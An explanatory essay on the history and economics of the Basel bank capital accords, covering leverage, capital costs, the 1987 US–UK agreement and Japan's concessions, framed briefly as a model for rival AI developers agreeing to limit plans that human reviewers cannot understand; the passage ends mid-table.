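# The Basel capital accords as a model for AI rivals accepting safety rules that limit performance

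## Bank capital, leverage and why a limit on them is costly

The Basel accords are international agreements on how much capital banks must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In July 1988 the central banks and bank supervisors of twelve countries agreed on a common minimum, known as Basel I, for banks that do business across borders. Heavy revisions followed in 2004 (Basel II) and from 2010 (Basel III). The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the accords, cannot enforce them, so each country has to put them into its own rules.

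The first accord, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), gives two aims. The first is a sounder international banking system, and the second is competitive equality, meaning that banks from different countries face the same rules and none gains from a laxer regulator. The second aim matters only if holding more capital costs a bank money that its rivals could save by holding less, and economists have disagreed for decades about how large that cost is.

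### A bank's balance sheet

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with its owners' money, called capital, and partly with borrowed money, much of it deposits. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 owes the other 95 to depositors and lenders. Its leverage, the size of its assets relative to its capital, is 20 to 1. A second bank with the same assets but capital of 10 owes 90, so its leverage is 10 to 1. Suppose each bank loses 6 on bad loans.

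| | Low-capital bank | High-capital bank |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 |
| Debts | 95 | 90 |
| Capital | 5 | 10 |
| Assets after a loss of 6 | 94 | 94 |
| Capital left | 0 | 4 |
| Shortfall for creditors | 1 | 0 |

The high-capital bank is poorer but can still pay everyone. The low-capital bank has failed. (Capital is not a pile of cash in a vault, although people often speak of banks "holding" it. It is a source of funds, and both banks here have lent out the same amount.)

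In an ordinary year, though, the owners of the low-capital bank do much better. Suppose assets earn 5% a year, debts cost 4%, and there are no other expenses. The low-capital bank earns 5, pays 3.8 in interest and keeps 1.2, a 24% return on its owners' capital of 5. The high-capital bank earns 5, pays 3.6 and keeps 1.4, a 14% return on capital of 10.

Leverage appeals to a bank's owners partly because creditors bear some of the losses. If each bank makes an investment that is equally likely to gain or lose 6, the investment earns nothing on average. The owners of the high-capital bank gain or lose the full 6, but the owners of the low-capital bank gain 6 or lose 5, because they cannot lose more than they put in. On average, the low-capital bank's owners gain 0.5 and its creditors lose 0.5.

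Creditors who saw this clearly would charge the low-capital bank more. But governments insure deposits and have often rescued large banks, which moves some of the loss to taxpayers and gives creditors less reason to care how much capital a bank has. The American record fits this account. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010) show in *An Analysis of the Impact of “Substantially Heightened” Capital Requirements on Large Financial Institutions* that capital at US commercial banks fell from more than 50% of assets in the 1840s to about 6% in the 1940s. It dropped noticeably after the laws that created the Federal Reserve and federal deposit insurance.

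### The 1988 capital ratio

The 1988 accord does not compare capital with total assets. Each type of asset has a risk weight, the percentage of its value that counts, and the sum of the weighted amounts is the bank's risk-weighted assets. The rule is then:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Here is how the main weights apply to a portfolio of 100.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
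|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Rich-country government debt | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Loans to companies | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank needs capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets of 60, or 4.8. With capital of 5, its ratio is 8.3% and it narrowly passes. If it sells 10 of its government debt and lends the money to companies, its risk-weighted assets rise to 70 and the requirement rises to 5.6. It must add 0.6 of capital or shrink. Under this formula, a bank holding only cash and rich-country government debt would need no capital.

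At least half of the required capital had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker items, such as some long-term debt that ranks behind deposits. "Rich-country" meant, roughly, the members of the OECD, a group of industrial economies. The accord also covered promises that do not yet appear among a bank's assets. A bank that committed to lend a company 10 at any time over the next two years had to count half of that, 5, as already lent.

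The Basel Committee argued that risk weights made comparisons between differently structured banking systems fairer, brought in off-balance-sheet promises more easily, and avoided penalising banks for owning safe assets that are easy to sell. It admitted that the weights rested on "broad-brush judgements", and they dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. The 8% minimum had no firmer scientific basis. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) describes it as a compromise: proposals of 10% and 9% had come up in 1985 and 1987, and most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%.

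### What capital costs

The usual case against higher capital runs like this. Shareholders take more risk than lenders and expect a higher return, so a bank that must use more shareholders' money pays more for its funds and has to charge more for its loans. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed what is wrong with this reasoning. The return that shareholders require depends on how much risk they bear, and they bear less of it when the bank borrows less. Under ideal conditions the required return on capital is:

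return on capital = return on assets + (debt ÷ capital) × (return on assets − interest rate on debt)

With the earlier figures, that gives 5% + 19 × 1% = 24% for the low-capital bank and 5% + 9 × 1% = 14% for the high-capital one. The low-capital bank raises 5% of its funds at 24% and 95% at 4%, while the high-capital bank raises 10% at 14% and 90% at 4%, so both pay an average of 5%. The higher return at the low-capital bank only compensates shareholders for higher risk, and switching from one funding mix to the other costs nobody anything.

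In theory, doubling a bank's capital should halve the sensitivity of its shares to swings in the stock market (their "beta"), and some evidence supports this. Kashyap and colleagues studied large US banks from 1976 to 2008. The typical bank had capital of about 7% of assets and a beta of about 0.90, so theory predicts a beta of 0.45 at 14% capital. Their estimate implies 0.58, which is reasonably close, though banks with riskier assets may also choose different amounts of capital, which would make the comparison less reliable.

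In practice, however, capital costs a bank more than debt. Companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends, so a bank that replaces debt with capital pays more tax. Investors also accept a lower return on short-term bank debt because it is safe and almost as handy as money. Selling new shares is also costly, because investors suspect that managers sell when the shares are overpriced. A bank can avoid the cost of selling shares by building up capital slowly out of profits, which is a good reason to phase in new requirements. The 1988 accord gave banks about four and a half years to comply.

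Kashyap and colleagues estimated the lasting costs. With interest at 7% and a tax rate of 35%, each extra percentage point of capital raises a bank's funding cost by about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Adding a generous allowance for the appeal of short-term debt, plus an arbitrary margin, raises the estimate to 4.5. Capital requirements ten percentage points higher would therefore raise loan rates by 25 to 45 basis points. The Clearing House Association, a trade group for large banks, paid for the study and would be expected to favor higher estimates.

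The official estimate from the same year is several times higher. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010) estimates that each extra percentage point of capital adds 13 basis points to lending rates, or 130 a year on a loan of 100,000. This assumes that shareholders keep demanding the same return of nearly 15% however safe the bank becomes, and that banks pass the whole cost on to borrowers. If shareholders demand 10% instead, the increase falls to 7 basis points. The Committee described its cost estimates as close to an upper bound.

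The two studies also use different units, since the Committee measured capital against risk-weighted assets and Kashyap and colleagues measured it against total assets. One percentage point of total assets is more capital than one point of risk-weighted assets, so the real gap between the estimates is wider than the gap between 13 and 2.5 basis points. In the example above, raising capital from 5 to 10 would add roughly 12 to 22 basis points to loan rates by Kashyap and colleagues' method and about 108 by the Committee's.

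Later estimates mostly fall in between. *The costs and benefits of bank capital* (de Bandt, Hancock and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the Basel Committee, lists estimates of how much loan rates rise for each percentage point of risk-weighted capital. The estimates are 2.5 basis points and 5 to 10 for Britain, 3 to 7 for the United States and 6 for Sweden. Most studies that measure the Modigliani-Miller effect find that it offsets about half of the extra cost, and the reviewers concluded that the 2010 study had probably overstated the effect on loan rates. But other studies, many of them by central banks, average 12 basis points. Taken together, the estimates imply that loan rates rise by more than banks' funding costs, which the reviewers called implausible. Some of the estimates must therefore be wrong, but nobody has established which.

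Borrowers do not share the cost evenly. In *The economic cost of capital*, de-Ramon and Straughan found that when capital at UK banks changes, the margin over the banks' benchmark rate moves more for loans to companies than for loans to households. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that the overall cost may have fallen, because investors now ask for a smaller premium to own bank shares instead of bank debt. The committee nevertheless cut its capital benchmark for UK banks from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, citing reasons that included lower average risk weights and better measurement of risk.

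For society, even the high estimate looks affordable. The Basel Committee's 2010 study put the cost of one more point of capital at 0.09% of national output. It also estimated that a country has a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, with a median cumulative loss of about 60% of a year's output. On those figures, an extra point of capital covers its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.15 percentage points. In the Committee's models, an extra point lowered that chance by much more at low levels of capital, and by about 0.2 points when capital rose from 12% to 13%. But the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. In data on 17 countries since 1870, discussed by de Bandt and colleagues, banks with more capital did not have fewer crises, though their countries had milder recessions afterwards.

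Kashyap and colleagues think banks resist capital requirements so hard, despite the small cost, because of competition. A carmaker can survive slightly more expensive funding because it also has a brand and good engineers. In many kinds of lending, cheap funding is almost the only advantage a bank has, and a bank whose funds cost just 20 basis points more than its rivals' might lose most of its business. That figure is illustrative, but they did find evidence for the mechanism. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, American states lifted restrictions on bank branches and out-of-state owners at different times. As competition grew, average capital fell by about half a percentage point from just over 7% of assets, and it fell most at the banks that had started with the most.

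A limit that would ruin one bank acting alone may therefore cost very little when all of its rivals accept it too, including lenders that are not banks. Kashyap and colleagues warned that strict rules for banks could push lending towards hedge funds and other firms outside bank regulation, so the financial system might be no safer even if each bank were.

### The Basel Committee and its accords

By the 1970s banks often had rivals in other countries, and their failures often caused losses abroad. In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a small West German bank, failed after speculating on currencies, and Franklin National Bank collapsed in the United States. Herstatt's failure in particular disrupted the foreign exchange markets. That September, as Amrein recounts, the central bank governors who met at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel decided to set up a standing committee of supervisors.

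Its early work was about who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. Capital came later. Bank capital in several countries had been shrinking for decades, and when Latin American governments ran into trouble with their debts in 1982, it became plain how little many large lenders had to absorb losses. The Committee's talks on a common standard sped up in 1987, after the United States and Britain had reached an agreement of their own. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, and the Basel Committee's own history gives these main steps:

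- **1974–75:** The governors found the Committee, which first meets in February 1975.
- **1988:** Basel I sets the 8% minimum, to apply in full by the end of 1992.
- **1996:** An amendment adds capital for trading losses and lets banks use internal models, their own statistical models of risk, to calculate it.
- **2004:** Basel II ties requirements more closely to measured risk and adds standards for supervision and disclosure.
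- **2010:** Basel III, the response to the financial crisis of 2007–09, demands more and better capital and adds a leverage ratio, a check that ignores risk weights.
- **2017:** The Committee completes Basel III, with new limits on what banks can gain from internal models.

Rival AI developers, and the states behind them, may face a similar problem. An AI system can propose an opaque plan, one that competent human reviewers cannot fully understand before it goes ahead. A developer that turns down such plans may give up performance that a less careful rival keeps. The question is whether these rivals could accept a shared limit on opaque plans, as countries with competing banks accepted a shared limit on leverage.

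## The agreement between the United States and Britain that led to the 1988 accord

The 1988 accord grew out of a bargain in American politics. In 1983 Congress ordered regulators to set minimum capital levels for US banks and to press other countries to strengthen theirs, so that American banks would not bear the cost alone. Most of those countries showed little interest. In January 1987 the United States and Britain, which hosted the two largest financial centres, agreed on a common standard, and within eighteen months twelve countries had accepted a version of it.

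### The debt crisis and the 1983 Act

When the Basel Committee began its work, its members had little common ground on capital. *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) reports that continental European countries tended to use risk-weighted ratios, while "Anglo-Saxon" countries had no formal ratio. Members also disagreed about subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its depositors and ordinary creditors. Germany did not count it as capital, while Luxembourg accepted it up to 50%. The Committee described these differences without trying to settle them.

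The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 made the subject urgent in Washington. The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to the indebted governments so that American banks would eventually get their money back. The IMF needed more money from its members to do this, and Congress had to approve the American share. *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) quotes the chairman of the House Banking Committee, who remarked that with millions unemployed, "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" was not a popular cause. But refusing the money could have deepened the crisis and hurt American exports. Congress agreed to fund the IMF in exchange for stricter regulation of the banks.

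The banks fought this. The vice chairman of Chase Manhattan called tighter controls on foreign lending "unwise, unnecessary and counterproductive". Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was also reluctant, and warned that extra capital charges would weaken American banks against foreign competitors. Hoping to prevent legislation, the regulators offered a mild five-point plan with no formal capital standard, but the banks' representatives rejected even that. Bankers then successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels under existing law. According to Blom, that victory tipped Congress towards writing a new law.

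In the International Lending Supervision Act, which took effect on 30 November 1983, Congress required each federal banking agency to set minimum levels of capital. The Act's text, in the United States Code's *International Lending Supervision* (2016), contains no capital ratio. An agency could treat a shortfall as an "unsafe and unsound practice" and order the bank to submit a plan for raising its capital. Examiners also had to consider a bank's exposure to troubled countries when judging whether it had enough capital. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, the agencies had set their own framework for examining that risk before the Act.

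Two other clauses dealt with foreign competition. One required the agencies to consult supervisors abroad about "effective and consistent" policies on international lending. The other required the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary to encourage other major banking countries to maintain and, where appropriate, strengthen the capital of their international banks. Neither clause included a penalty for countries that declined.

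### The regulator's dilemma

Volcker took the idea to Basel in March 1984. The other supervisors greeted his plans "with a yawn", as an insider later told the political scientist Ethan Kapstein. According to Amrein, Volcker suggested a leverage ratio of 5%, which the central bank governors rejected.

Blom gives two reasons for the cool reception. The Committee's earlier attempt at common definitions had produced six tiers of capital and seven categories of assets, so that every member could keep its own rules. The European Community was also working on its own standard. Progress was slow, and the Congressional Research Service (1985) still described attention to bank capital as uneven across countries and possibly inadequate in some.

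Regulators also faced a deeper problem, which Kapstein called the regulator's dilemma. A regulator wants its banks to be safe but also to win business from foreign rivals, and higher capital requirements make banks safer but less competitive. *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (Lichtenstein, 1988) describes the result, in the words of the banking scholar Richard Dale, as "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation".

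To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a country's regulator values the safety its banks gain from tighter rules at 3. If only one country tightens its rules, its banks lose business worth 5 to the other country's banks.

| | B tightens | B does not tighten |
|---|---|---|
| **A tightens** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A does not tighten** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

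If regulator B tightens, regulator A gets 3 by tightening and 5 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −2 by tightening and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back in both cases, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 0 each, although they would get 3 each if both tightened.

It arises only if the lost business is worth more than the extra safety. A regulator badly frightened by a banking crisis might value the extra safety at 6 and tighten alone. A regulator that thinks its banks already have enough capital might value it at 0 and would gain nothing even from a joint agreement.

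American regulators behaved much as the table predicts. In January 1986 they proposed capital requirements based on risk, and US banks complained that foreign rivals without such rules would have an advantage. In response, the regulators worked out a joint proposal with Britain, but Lichtenstein notes that they still put off final action until more countries had joined.

The two central banks described the same conflict when they extended their proposal to currency and interest-rate contracts in March 1987. They were "determined to require adequate capital support" for future losses, according to *U.S., Britain Agree Further Bank Capital Proposals*, a news report of the time reproduced on the software site MetaCPAN. But they also worried that overly strict requirements would stop American and British banks from pricing these contracts competitively.

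### The agreement of January 1987

Britain was a natural partner for the United States because London had the largest presence of American banks in Europe, and the Bank of England already measured capital against risk-weighted assets, a method that had inspired the American proposals. Blom adds that the British may have had doubts about the rules under discussion in the European Community. Banks in both countries encouraged a deal because they knew that different rules distorted competition.

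The two sides announced their agreement on 8 January 1987. According to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), it followed three months of discussions in Washington and London. The notice presents the agreement as a response to "growing demands from banks with international activities" for national rules to converge, and expresses the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

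The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) sets out what the two countries agreed to count as primary capital, the kind that can absorb losses while a bank stays open. Shareholders' equity and retained profits counted without limit. Some weaker items, such as certain preferred shares and perpetual debt, counted only up to half the total of equity and retained profits. The system had five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and covered guarantees and lending commitments as well as loans.

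The proposal did not include a minimum ratio, which the authorities intended to publish later. They also intended to set a separate, confidential ratio for each bank, which they expected to be higher than the minimum in most cases. Banks had until 16 April to comment. The American authorities planned to keep their existing ratios of capital to total assets alongside the new requirements for a time.

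Two of the three American agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, objected in a footnote to how the joint proposal treated government debt. The proposal gave this debt a weight of 10% if it matured within a year and 25% if it matured later. The higher weight was a rough allowance for the risk that rising interest rates would lower the price of long-term bonds. The two agencies pointed out that a bank's exposure to interest rates depends on all its assets and debts together, so the maturity of one bond is a poor guide to it. They wanted national examiners to judge this risk bank by bank. The other authorities accepted the reasoning but kept the two weights until they had a better method.

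This was a narrow version of a wider objection to common rules. A national examiner can consider how a particular bank works, while a formula shared by several countries has to ignore much of that. Volcker had earlier feared the harm from tightening rules if foreign rivals did not. An international agreement could address that fear, but not the two agencies' objection.

### Access to New York and London

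The agreement still left American and British banks exposed to competition from banks in other countries. But most large international banks wanted to do business in New York and London, which gave the American and British authorities some power over them.

In this version of the example, each of the two regulators oversees a major financial centre and can refuse entry to banks that do not meet the standard. If A tightens its rules and B does not, A shuts out B's banks. Business worth only 1, instead of 5, then moves from A's banks to B's, and B's banks also lose business worth 4 in A's market.

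| | B tightens | B does not tighten |
|---|---|---|
| **A tightens** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets −3 |
| **A does not tighten** | A gets −3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each regulator now does better by tightening, whatever the other does. Once both have tightened, a third country gets 3 if it joins and −3 if it stays out. Even a regulator that sees no benefit in more capital would rather join and get 0 than stay out and get −3.

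The second financial centre matters a good deal because, if only New York shut out foreign banks, they might do nearly all the same business from London. Suppose a country that refused to tighten its rules still gained 5 from its rivals and lost only 1 in New York. It would end up with 4, more than the 3 it could get by joining.

Refusing entry also hurts the host, which loses foreign lending and jobs and may face retaliation. In the table, a regulator that tightens while the other holds back gets 2. If its losses from shutting out foreign banks exceeded 2, it would do better not to tighten at all, and other countries might reasonably doubt the threat.

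The public documents of 1987 are much milder than this table. Neither of the papers published on 8 January has a clause about refusing entry. The closest provision is a planned common minimum that would apply "to all banks in both countries", which seems to include foreign-owned banks licensed there. The International Banking Act of 1978 similarly required foreign banks operating in the United States to meet requirements equivalent to those for American banks, according to the GAO. The 1983 Act was more limited. Regulators could apply its capital provisions to a foreign bank's American branches, but Congress expressly excluded the foreign bank itself.

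The British government's public statements were mild as well. Eight days after the announcement, a member of Parliament asked whether other major banking countries were likely to adopt similar requirements. Ian Stewart, a Treasury minister, replied that the agreement would "encourage further international co-operation", according to Hansard's *International Banking Supervision* (1987). He said talks with Europe and Japan were under way and that it was too early to know what the next steps would be.

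The evidence for a threat is mostly officials' actions and later accounts. Blom writes of a "not-always-subtle threat" that the two centres would close to banks regulated under different standards. He reports that several Japanese banks' applications to enter the American market were postponed, while American and British policymakers made statements meant to make Japan conform.

Despite the delays, the Federal Reserve Board approved applications from at least three large Japanese banks well before the twelve countries had an accord. Its *Approval of application of Sumitomo Trust and Banking Co., Ltd* (1987) is dated 17 July, two months before Japan settled with the United States and Britain, and one governor, Seger, dissented. In early September the Board let Mitsui Trust and Yasuda Trust become US bank holding companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Federal Reserve Board approved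 applications by...* (1987).

Congress set an explicit condition only in 1991, when it passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Request for Comments and Interim Amendments to Regulation K (International Banking Operations)* (1992), a foreign bank applying to operate in the United States now had to have home authorities that comprehensively supervised its whole banking group. Congress also ordered a comparison of foreign capital standards with the Basel accord, which the Federal Reserve Board and U.S. Treasury published as the *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992).

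So other governments had good reason in 1987 to fear losing access, but the two countries had not publicly committed to excluding anyone. The phrase "threat of exclusion", common in histories of the accord, suggests a firmer policy than these documents show.

### From two countries to twelve

The Basel Committee decided to negotiate its own accord the same month the Anglo-American agreement appeared. Amrein describes that agreement as a *fait accompli* that bypassed the Committee, although the Bank of England's notice lists two years of work in Basel as one of its sources. The other members now had a practical reason to join the talks, since they could not influence the final rules otherwise.

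The United States and Britain turned first to Japan. The three countries reached agreement by September 1987, after Japan won permission to count part of its banks' unrealised gains on shares as capital. Serious negotiations moved to the full Committee only after that, and some smaller members resented it. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that the willingness to cooperate internationally "could suffer damage in the long run".

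By December the supervisors broadly agreed and published a draft for comment. Bankers were fairly quiet. Blom suggests that the speed of the agreement had surprised them and that they mistakenly expected to get what they wanted when each country wrote its own rules. The Basel Committee reported that banks welcomed the general shape of the framework and wanted countries to apply it as uniformly as possible.

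Banks did influence one important choice. The Committee had asked whether the risk weights should separate domestic borrowers from foreign ones or favour a selected group of countries. Banks in the member countries overwhelmingly preferred a selected group. They argued that a simple domestic-foreign split would ignore large differences between foreign countries and discourage banks from holding the debt of major foreign governments. The European Community also wanted equal treatment for claims on its member states. The Committee chose to favour a group made up of the OECD countries and a few others that had special lending arrangements with the IMF.

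The central bank governors endorsed the final text in July 1988.

### What made the terms acceptable

Countries agreed on the 8% minimum more easily than on what banks could count towards it. The minimum was the same for every country, and a single number made it easy to see whether a bank had complied. Any country could still set a higher minimum at home.

Banks in several countries relied on kinds of capital that other countries distrusted. The Committee gave core capital the same strict definition everywhere, but it let national supervisors choose which of the weaker, supplementary items to allow. Most of the disputed items qualified as supplementary capital.

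| Item | Country where it mattered | Treatment in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual preferred shares whose missed dividends are never made up | United States | Core |
| Subordinated debt with a fixed term | United States and Britain | Supplementary, up to half of core capital |
| General reserves for loan losses | France | Supplementary, with a fallback limit of 1.25% of risk-weighted assets |
| Hidden reserves | Switzerland | Supplementary |
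| Unrealised gains on shares | Japan | Supplementary, at 45% of the gain |

These concessions meant that two banks could report the same ratio while holding different amounts of core capital, the kind every country accepted as sound. For example, with risk-weighted assets of 100, a bank with 8 of core capital and a bank with 4 of core capital and 4 of supplementary items would both report 8%. Germany pushed for a stricter definition of capital. A footnote in the accord records that one unnamed member believed only core capital should count and would keep pressing for a change.

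Banks also had until the end of 1992 to meet the full 8% minimum. There was no formal minimum at first, though the Committee expected weak banks not to let their capital fall any further. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990. A bank with capital of 5 and unchanged risk-weighted assets of 100 would have had to add 2.25 by that date and another 0.75 by the end of 1992. Until then, banks could also count some supplementary items towards the core requirement.

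The Committee described the accord as a statement "agreed by all its members", which national authorities intended to put into effect, and called its contents "recommendations". It was not a treaty, so no country had to ratify it. Some countries could apply it through their existing supervisory powers, while others needed new legislation. This informality helped regulators move quickly, but it also let a country fall short of the accord without breaking a binding international promise.

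Each supervisor enforced the rules on its own banks. The requirement applied to a whole banking group, including its financial subsidiaries, so a bank could not avoid the requirement by lending through a subsidiary. The 1983 Act already allowed American regulators to order a bank to raise its capital. In 1989, the European Community wrote most of the accord into two directives, which made similar requirements legally binding on its members. The directives covered banks generally, while the accord was aimed at banks with significant international business.

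### Adoption beyond the Committee

More than 100 countries eventually adopted rules based on the accord, though the Committee could not compel any of them. It sent the text to supervisors around the world and encouraged them to apply it to banks with significant international business. Even before the accord, the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking (1987) listed the Anglo-American agreement in his report for 1986 as one of three factors that would affect supervision there.

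Access to foreign markets probably helped persuade countries outside the OECD to adopt the accord. After 1991 a country whose banks wanted to enter the United States had to show that it supervised them properly, and using a familiar international standard was an obvious way to start. The accord offered these countries little else. An international bank lending 100 to an OECD government needed no capital for the loan, but the same loan in foreign currency to a government outside the favoured group required 8 in capital. Adopting the accord did not change a country's risk weight. Blom points out that none of the countries outside the favoured group had taken part in the negotiations.

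GAO's 1991 report *International Banking* found that most of the covered banks in six member countries already met the minimum standards or came close. Banks had raised more capital and disclosed more about their finances. Lichtenstein had been even more hopeful in 1988, writing that the agreement "leaves no room for competitive laxity in capital requirements".

Supervisors had quite a lot of room to be lenient, because a capital ratio is only as accurate as the accounts behind it. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8 just meets the 8% standard. If it has an unrecognised loss of 3 on loans that carry a risk weight of 100%, its real capital is 5 and its real risk-weighted assets are 97, so its true ratio is about 5.2%. A lenient supervisor can let this continue without changing the 8% rule. The Committee warned that capital ratios "may provide a misleading guide" when judged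 in isolation. It promised to work towards common practices for recognising losses, but in 1988 each country still had its own.

Japan became the best-known example of weak compliance. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, argues that Japanese compliance fell short of the accord's spirit throughout the 1990s because domestic institutions were weak and regulators were not always willing to enforce it. Foreign supervisors could see the ratios banks reported, but they largely had to rely on the home supervisor to check the underlying loans.

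## Japan's acceptance of the accord and the dispute over who gained

American and British bankers complained about Japanese banks more than about any other foreign rivals. Tamura reports that Japanese banks held 5% of the world's foreign bank assets in 1980 and 38% in 1988, about three times the American share. They also had very little capital, and many bankers in Japan believed that the United States and Britain had designed the common standard to slow their growth. But Japan's negotiators won a concession on share gains that let their banks meet the standard easily while share prices were rising. Scholars still disagree about who gained from the accord.

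### Growth on thin capital

By the end of 1987 Japanese banks had 13% of the American market for commercial and industrial loans, up from less than 1% a decade earlier. In California their share of the banking market reached 25%. Rival bankers blamed Japan's lax capital rules.

A bank that wants to earn 15% a year on its capital must make a profit of 0.90 on a loan of 100 if it holds capital of 6 against the loan, but only 0.45 if it holds 3. With less capital, it can therefore charge 0.45 percentage points less interest. In theory, investors should demand a higher return from the riskier bank, which would cancel much of this advantage. But the Japanese government had a policy of not letting any bank fail. *Governance pattern and market structure* (Blom, 2009) describes the "convoy system", in which supervisors persuaded healthy banks to take over troubled ones. Lenders therefore had little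 reason to care how much capital a Japanese bank had.

Thin capital only partly explains the Japanese banks' expansion abroad. Japan had a large current account surplus, low interest rates and, after 1985, a strong yen, and its banks followed its manufacturers as they expanded overseas. Tamura doubts that Japanese banks priced their loans to reach a target return on capital. Large American banks had also been thinly capitalised not long before. By Blom's figures, equity at the 17 largest was 3.69% of total assets in 1980.

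### What the ministry and the banks wanted

Tamura argues that Japan's Ministry of Finance had been trying for years to make the banks it supervised hold more capital, and that the banks had blocked it. Foreigners often assumed that the ministry was helping the banks expand. In May 1986 the ministry issued guidelines that set minimum capital at 4% of total assets. Banks with branches abroad also had to reach 6% under a looser definition of capital, which counted 70% of their unrealised gains on shares.

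These gains were large because Japanese banks had owned shares in other companies for decades and recorded them at their purchase price. If a bank had bought shares for 2 and they were now worth 12, its unrealised gain of 10 did not appear in its accounts. Banks traditionally sold some of these shares when they needed money to cover bad loans.

In March 1987 none of Japan's 13 big commercial banks, the "city banks", met the 4% minimum. Their ratios ranged from 2.6% to 3.6% on the stricter definition and from 8.7% to 11.3% on the looser one. Over the next six months, eight of the 13 let their stricter ratio fall further. The ministry had no legal power to punish them.

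The Anglo-American agreement of January 1987 gave Japan's Ministry of Finance a new way to put pressure on Japanese banks. Officials worried that the banks had too little capital to support their foreign lending, and that managers who had never had to fear failure were poor at judging risk. But they also did not want the banks to lose business abroad, so they sought tougher rules at home while asking foreign regulators to count unrealised gains as capital.

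The banks wanted to keep their advantage but feared losing access to New York and London. Mitsui Bank, whose president chaired the national bankers' federation, sent its objections to all three governments. It argued that unrealised gains had cushioned banks well against loan losses, that collateral backed most loans, and that Japanese supervisors continuously monitored the quality of bank assets. Tamura finds these claims unconvincing because the banks were ignoring their own country's capital rules.

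### The 45% concession

When the Basel Committee met in April 1987, Japan objected to using the Anglo-American proposal as a starting point because it did not count unrealised gains on shares as capital. The American and British delegates replied that share prices were too volatile for such gains to count. Germany opposed any wider definition of capital. Japan was isolated, but it was home to seven of the world's ten largest banks, and an accord without Japan would not have addressed the American banks' main complaint.

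In early June William Taylor of the Federal Reserve led a delegation to Japan. Ministry officials showed the visitors that the Anglo-American formula gave Japanese banks very low ratios, British banks very high ones, and American banks ratios in between. They compared these ratios with credit ratings from Moody's, an American agency. Nine Japanese banks had its top rating, but among the big American banks only J.P. Morgan did. Chase Manhattan was five steps lower, and BankAmerica was below investment grade. According to Tamura, the Americans then dropped their outright opposition to counting the gains.

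The comparison was weaker evidence than it looked. A credit rating measures how likely creditors are to be repaid, and a government that never lets a bank fail makes repayment more likely however little capital the bank has.

Later that month the Committee agreed to divide capital into core and supplementary tiers, so that the disputed gains could count as supplementary capital, and Japan accepted the proposal in principle. Japanese banks had wanted to count 70% of their gains, as under the 1986 guidelines. By August share prices had risen enough that a lower percentage would suffice, and the banks' federation announced, "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible". On 13 September regulators from Japan, the United States and Britain met in London and agreed on 45%.

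The Basel Committee said the 55% discount allowed for both volatile share prices and the tax due when a bank sold the shares. Tamura puts that tax at 50% to 60%. A bank that sold shares with a gain of 100 and paid the tax in full would keep 40 to 50. The discount counted 45 of that gain as capital, so it allowed for the tax but left almost nothing for a fall in prices.

Japan also benefited from flexibility over the shares that banks owned in each other. If two banks buy equal amounts of new shares from each other, both report more capital although no outside money has come in. The Committee disapproved of cross-holdings designed to inflate capital but let national supervisors decide whether to deduct other holdings. Japan's ministry chose to deduct cross-holdings only where banks had deliberately arranged them to boost capital, and it interpreted "deliberately" in the banks' favour.

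Meanwhile, the ministry took advantage of the banks' absence from the talks by selectively leaking information and warning that the final terms might be severe. The banks began raising capital in April 1987 and sold about 10 trillion yen of shares and similar securities over three years. But their assets grew just as fast, so the extra capital did little to reduce their leverage.

### Capital that rose and fell with share prices

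With other supplementary items left out, the concession changed a Japanese bank's ratio to:

capital ratio = (core capital + 45% of unrealised gains) ÷ risk-weighted assets

Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 and core capital of 4.5. It bought its shares long ago for 2.

| | Before the boom | At the peak | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of shares | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Unrealised gain | 3 | 10 | 4 |
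| Gain counted as capital | 1.35 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Core capital | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Capital ratio | 5.85% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

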